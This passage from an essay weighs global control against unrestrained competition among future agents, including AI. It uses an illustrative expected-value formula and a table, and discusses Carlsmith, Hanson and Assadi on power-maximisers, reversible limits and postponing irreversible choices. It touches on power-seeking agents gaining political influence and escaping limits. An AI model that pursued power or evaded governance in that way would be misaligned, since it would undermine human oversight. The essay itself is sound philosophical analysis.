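### A rough comparison

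A simple formula shows how these judgements combine. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody can measure the quantities. Let a world under good control be worth 1, a world under failed control b, and a world without control u. Zero stands for a world that is neither good nor bad. If control has a probability q of turning out well, then its expected value is q + (1 − q)b, so control is better when

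q + (1 − q)b > u, which means q > (u − b)/(1 − b).

If failed control is worth nothing, q must simply exceed u. Someone who thinks uncontrolled competition would achieve 80 per cent of what good control could achieve should therefore demand more than an 80 per cent chance of success. Someone who puts the figure at 20 per cent needs only a 20 per cent chance. The required chance rises if failed control would be worse than nothing, as a cruel and permanent tyranny would be:

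| Value of failed control (b) | Required chance if u = 0.8 | Required chance if u = 0.5 | Required chance if u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 87% | 67% | 47% |
| −1 | 90% | 75% | 60% |

The possibility of tyranny raises the required chance most for people who are pessimistic about competition. Changing b from 0 to −1 raises it by 10 percentage points if u is 0.8, but by 40 if u is 0.2. If competition would also lead to terrible suffering, so that u fell to −0.5, a 25 per cent chance would be enough even with b at −1.

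The value of u depends on who would win and what the winners would do. Suppose power-maximisers have a 30 per cent chance of winning, and the future otherwise goes as well as it would under good control. If their world is worth 0.1, u is 0.73, and if it is worth 0.5, u is 0.85. Doubts about whether power-maximisers would be conscious therefore matter less if agents with good values can compete successfully, as they probably could if defence is easier than attack in space.

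Hanson makes a similar comparison in words. He would consider gambling on a single ruling AI if he were quite sure that every alternative was almost worthless in the long run and that only the gamble could produce substantial value. He thinks the real situation is nothing like that. In terms of the formula, he believes u is high, and his fears of rot, self-destruction and a ban on expansion are reasons to think q is low.

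People will also disagree about q, and those who expect to run the authority have a motive to overestimate q. Assadi gives everyone a reason for caution. If competition has shaped history more than deliberate decisions have, people should doubt that their own decisions can stop competition.

The formula also implies that limits people can repeal are worth trying with a much lower chance of success than limits that might be permanent. If control failed but competition could then resume, b would be close to u. With u at 0.8 and b at 0.7, control needs only a 33 per cent chance of success, compared with 80 per cent when b is 0.

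### Narrower kinds of control

One way to make failure less harmful is to control fewer things. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that society could allow every value system except those of power-maximisers, with whom nobody can bargain. Carlsmith said one might also exclude sadists, though they are not necessarily good competitors. He agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous. But someone would first have to examine every other way good values might be at a disadvantage, such as moral limits or the need to protect the weak. Values also lie on a gradient, so people would dispute where to draw the boundary of even a short list of exclusions.

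A short list would intrude less on everyone else's choices, but enforcing it everywhere would still give the enforcer enough power to become a tyrant, so the choice of enforcer matters as much as the length of the list. Assadi suggests that promoting agreements between states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

Another audience member remarked that Carlsmith's position sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, which is to let firms compete but forbid some ways of winning. The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, for example, restricted child labour and required many employers to pay extra for long hours. A kind employer who made these changes alone might have lost business to a harsher one. Competition law can also limit a firm's power, whatever the firm's motives. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that broke Standard Oil into 34 companies.

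Democracies can also reverse their mistakes. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, after it had enriched criminals and lost public support. However, this works only while voters have more power than the interests they regulate. Carlsmith's paperclip lovers steadily gain influence over politics and public opinion by honest means, so they could eventually vote away any limit on their growth. A national law also does not bind foreign competitors, which is why Bostrom wanted a singleton.

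People could also postpone the largest decisions. Carlsmith argues that civilization should become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-term course, and that the choice should be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate. He thinks the reasons for including all of humanity also apply to AI systems whose welfare matters, even if they want different things.

Suppose that control has a 50 per cent chance of success today, that success would be worth 1 and failure −0.5, and that uncontrolled competition would be worth 0.3. Control today is not worth trying, because its expected value is only 0.25. If waiting would raise the chance of success to 80 per cent, the expected value of control would rise to 0.7. Even with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.63. But somebody would have to stop others from making an irreversible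 choice during the wait, such as launching self-copying probes, and whoever had that temporary power might try to keep it.

Carlsmith concluded in his July talk that the best futures would require people to prevent or limit a good deal of competition, at least from power-maximisers, despite the many risks. He thought a world of unrestrained competition might be so bad that nobody should simply accept it. He favoured a middle course between control and freedom, which he admitted was a rather boring answer.

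Hanson's disagreement is the most serious. He argues that competition is the only robust remedy for rot. If he is right, any worldwide authority will probably fail eventually, however good its founders' intentions. This is a strong argument against a permanent singleton, but a much weaker one against limits that several independent states agree on and can repeal. However, power-maximisers would also find those limits easier to escape.

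Carlsmith's conclusion is about what the best futures require, so it could be true even if Hanson is right to advise against attempting control. Suppose that successful control is worth 1, uncontrolled competition 0.8 and failed control −0.5, and that control has a 60 per cent chance of success. The attempt then has an expected value of 0.4, half that of leaving competition alone, even though control is the only way to reach the best future.
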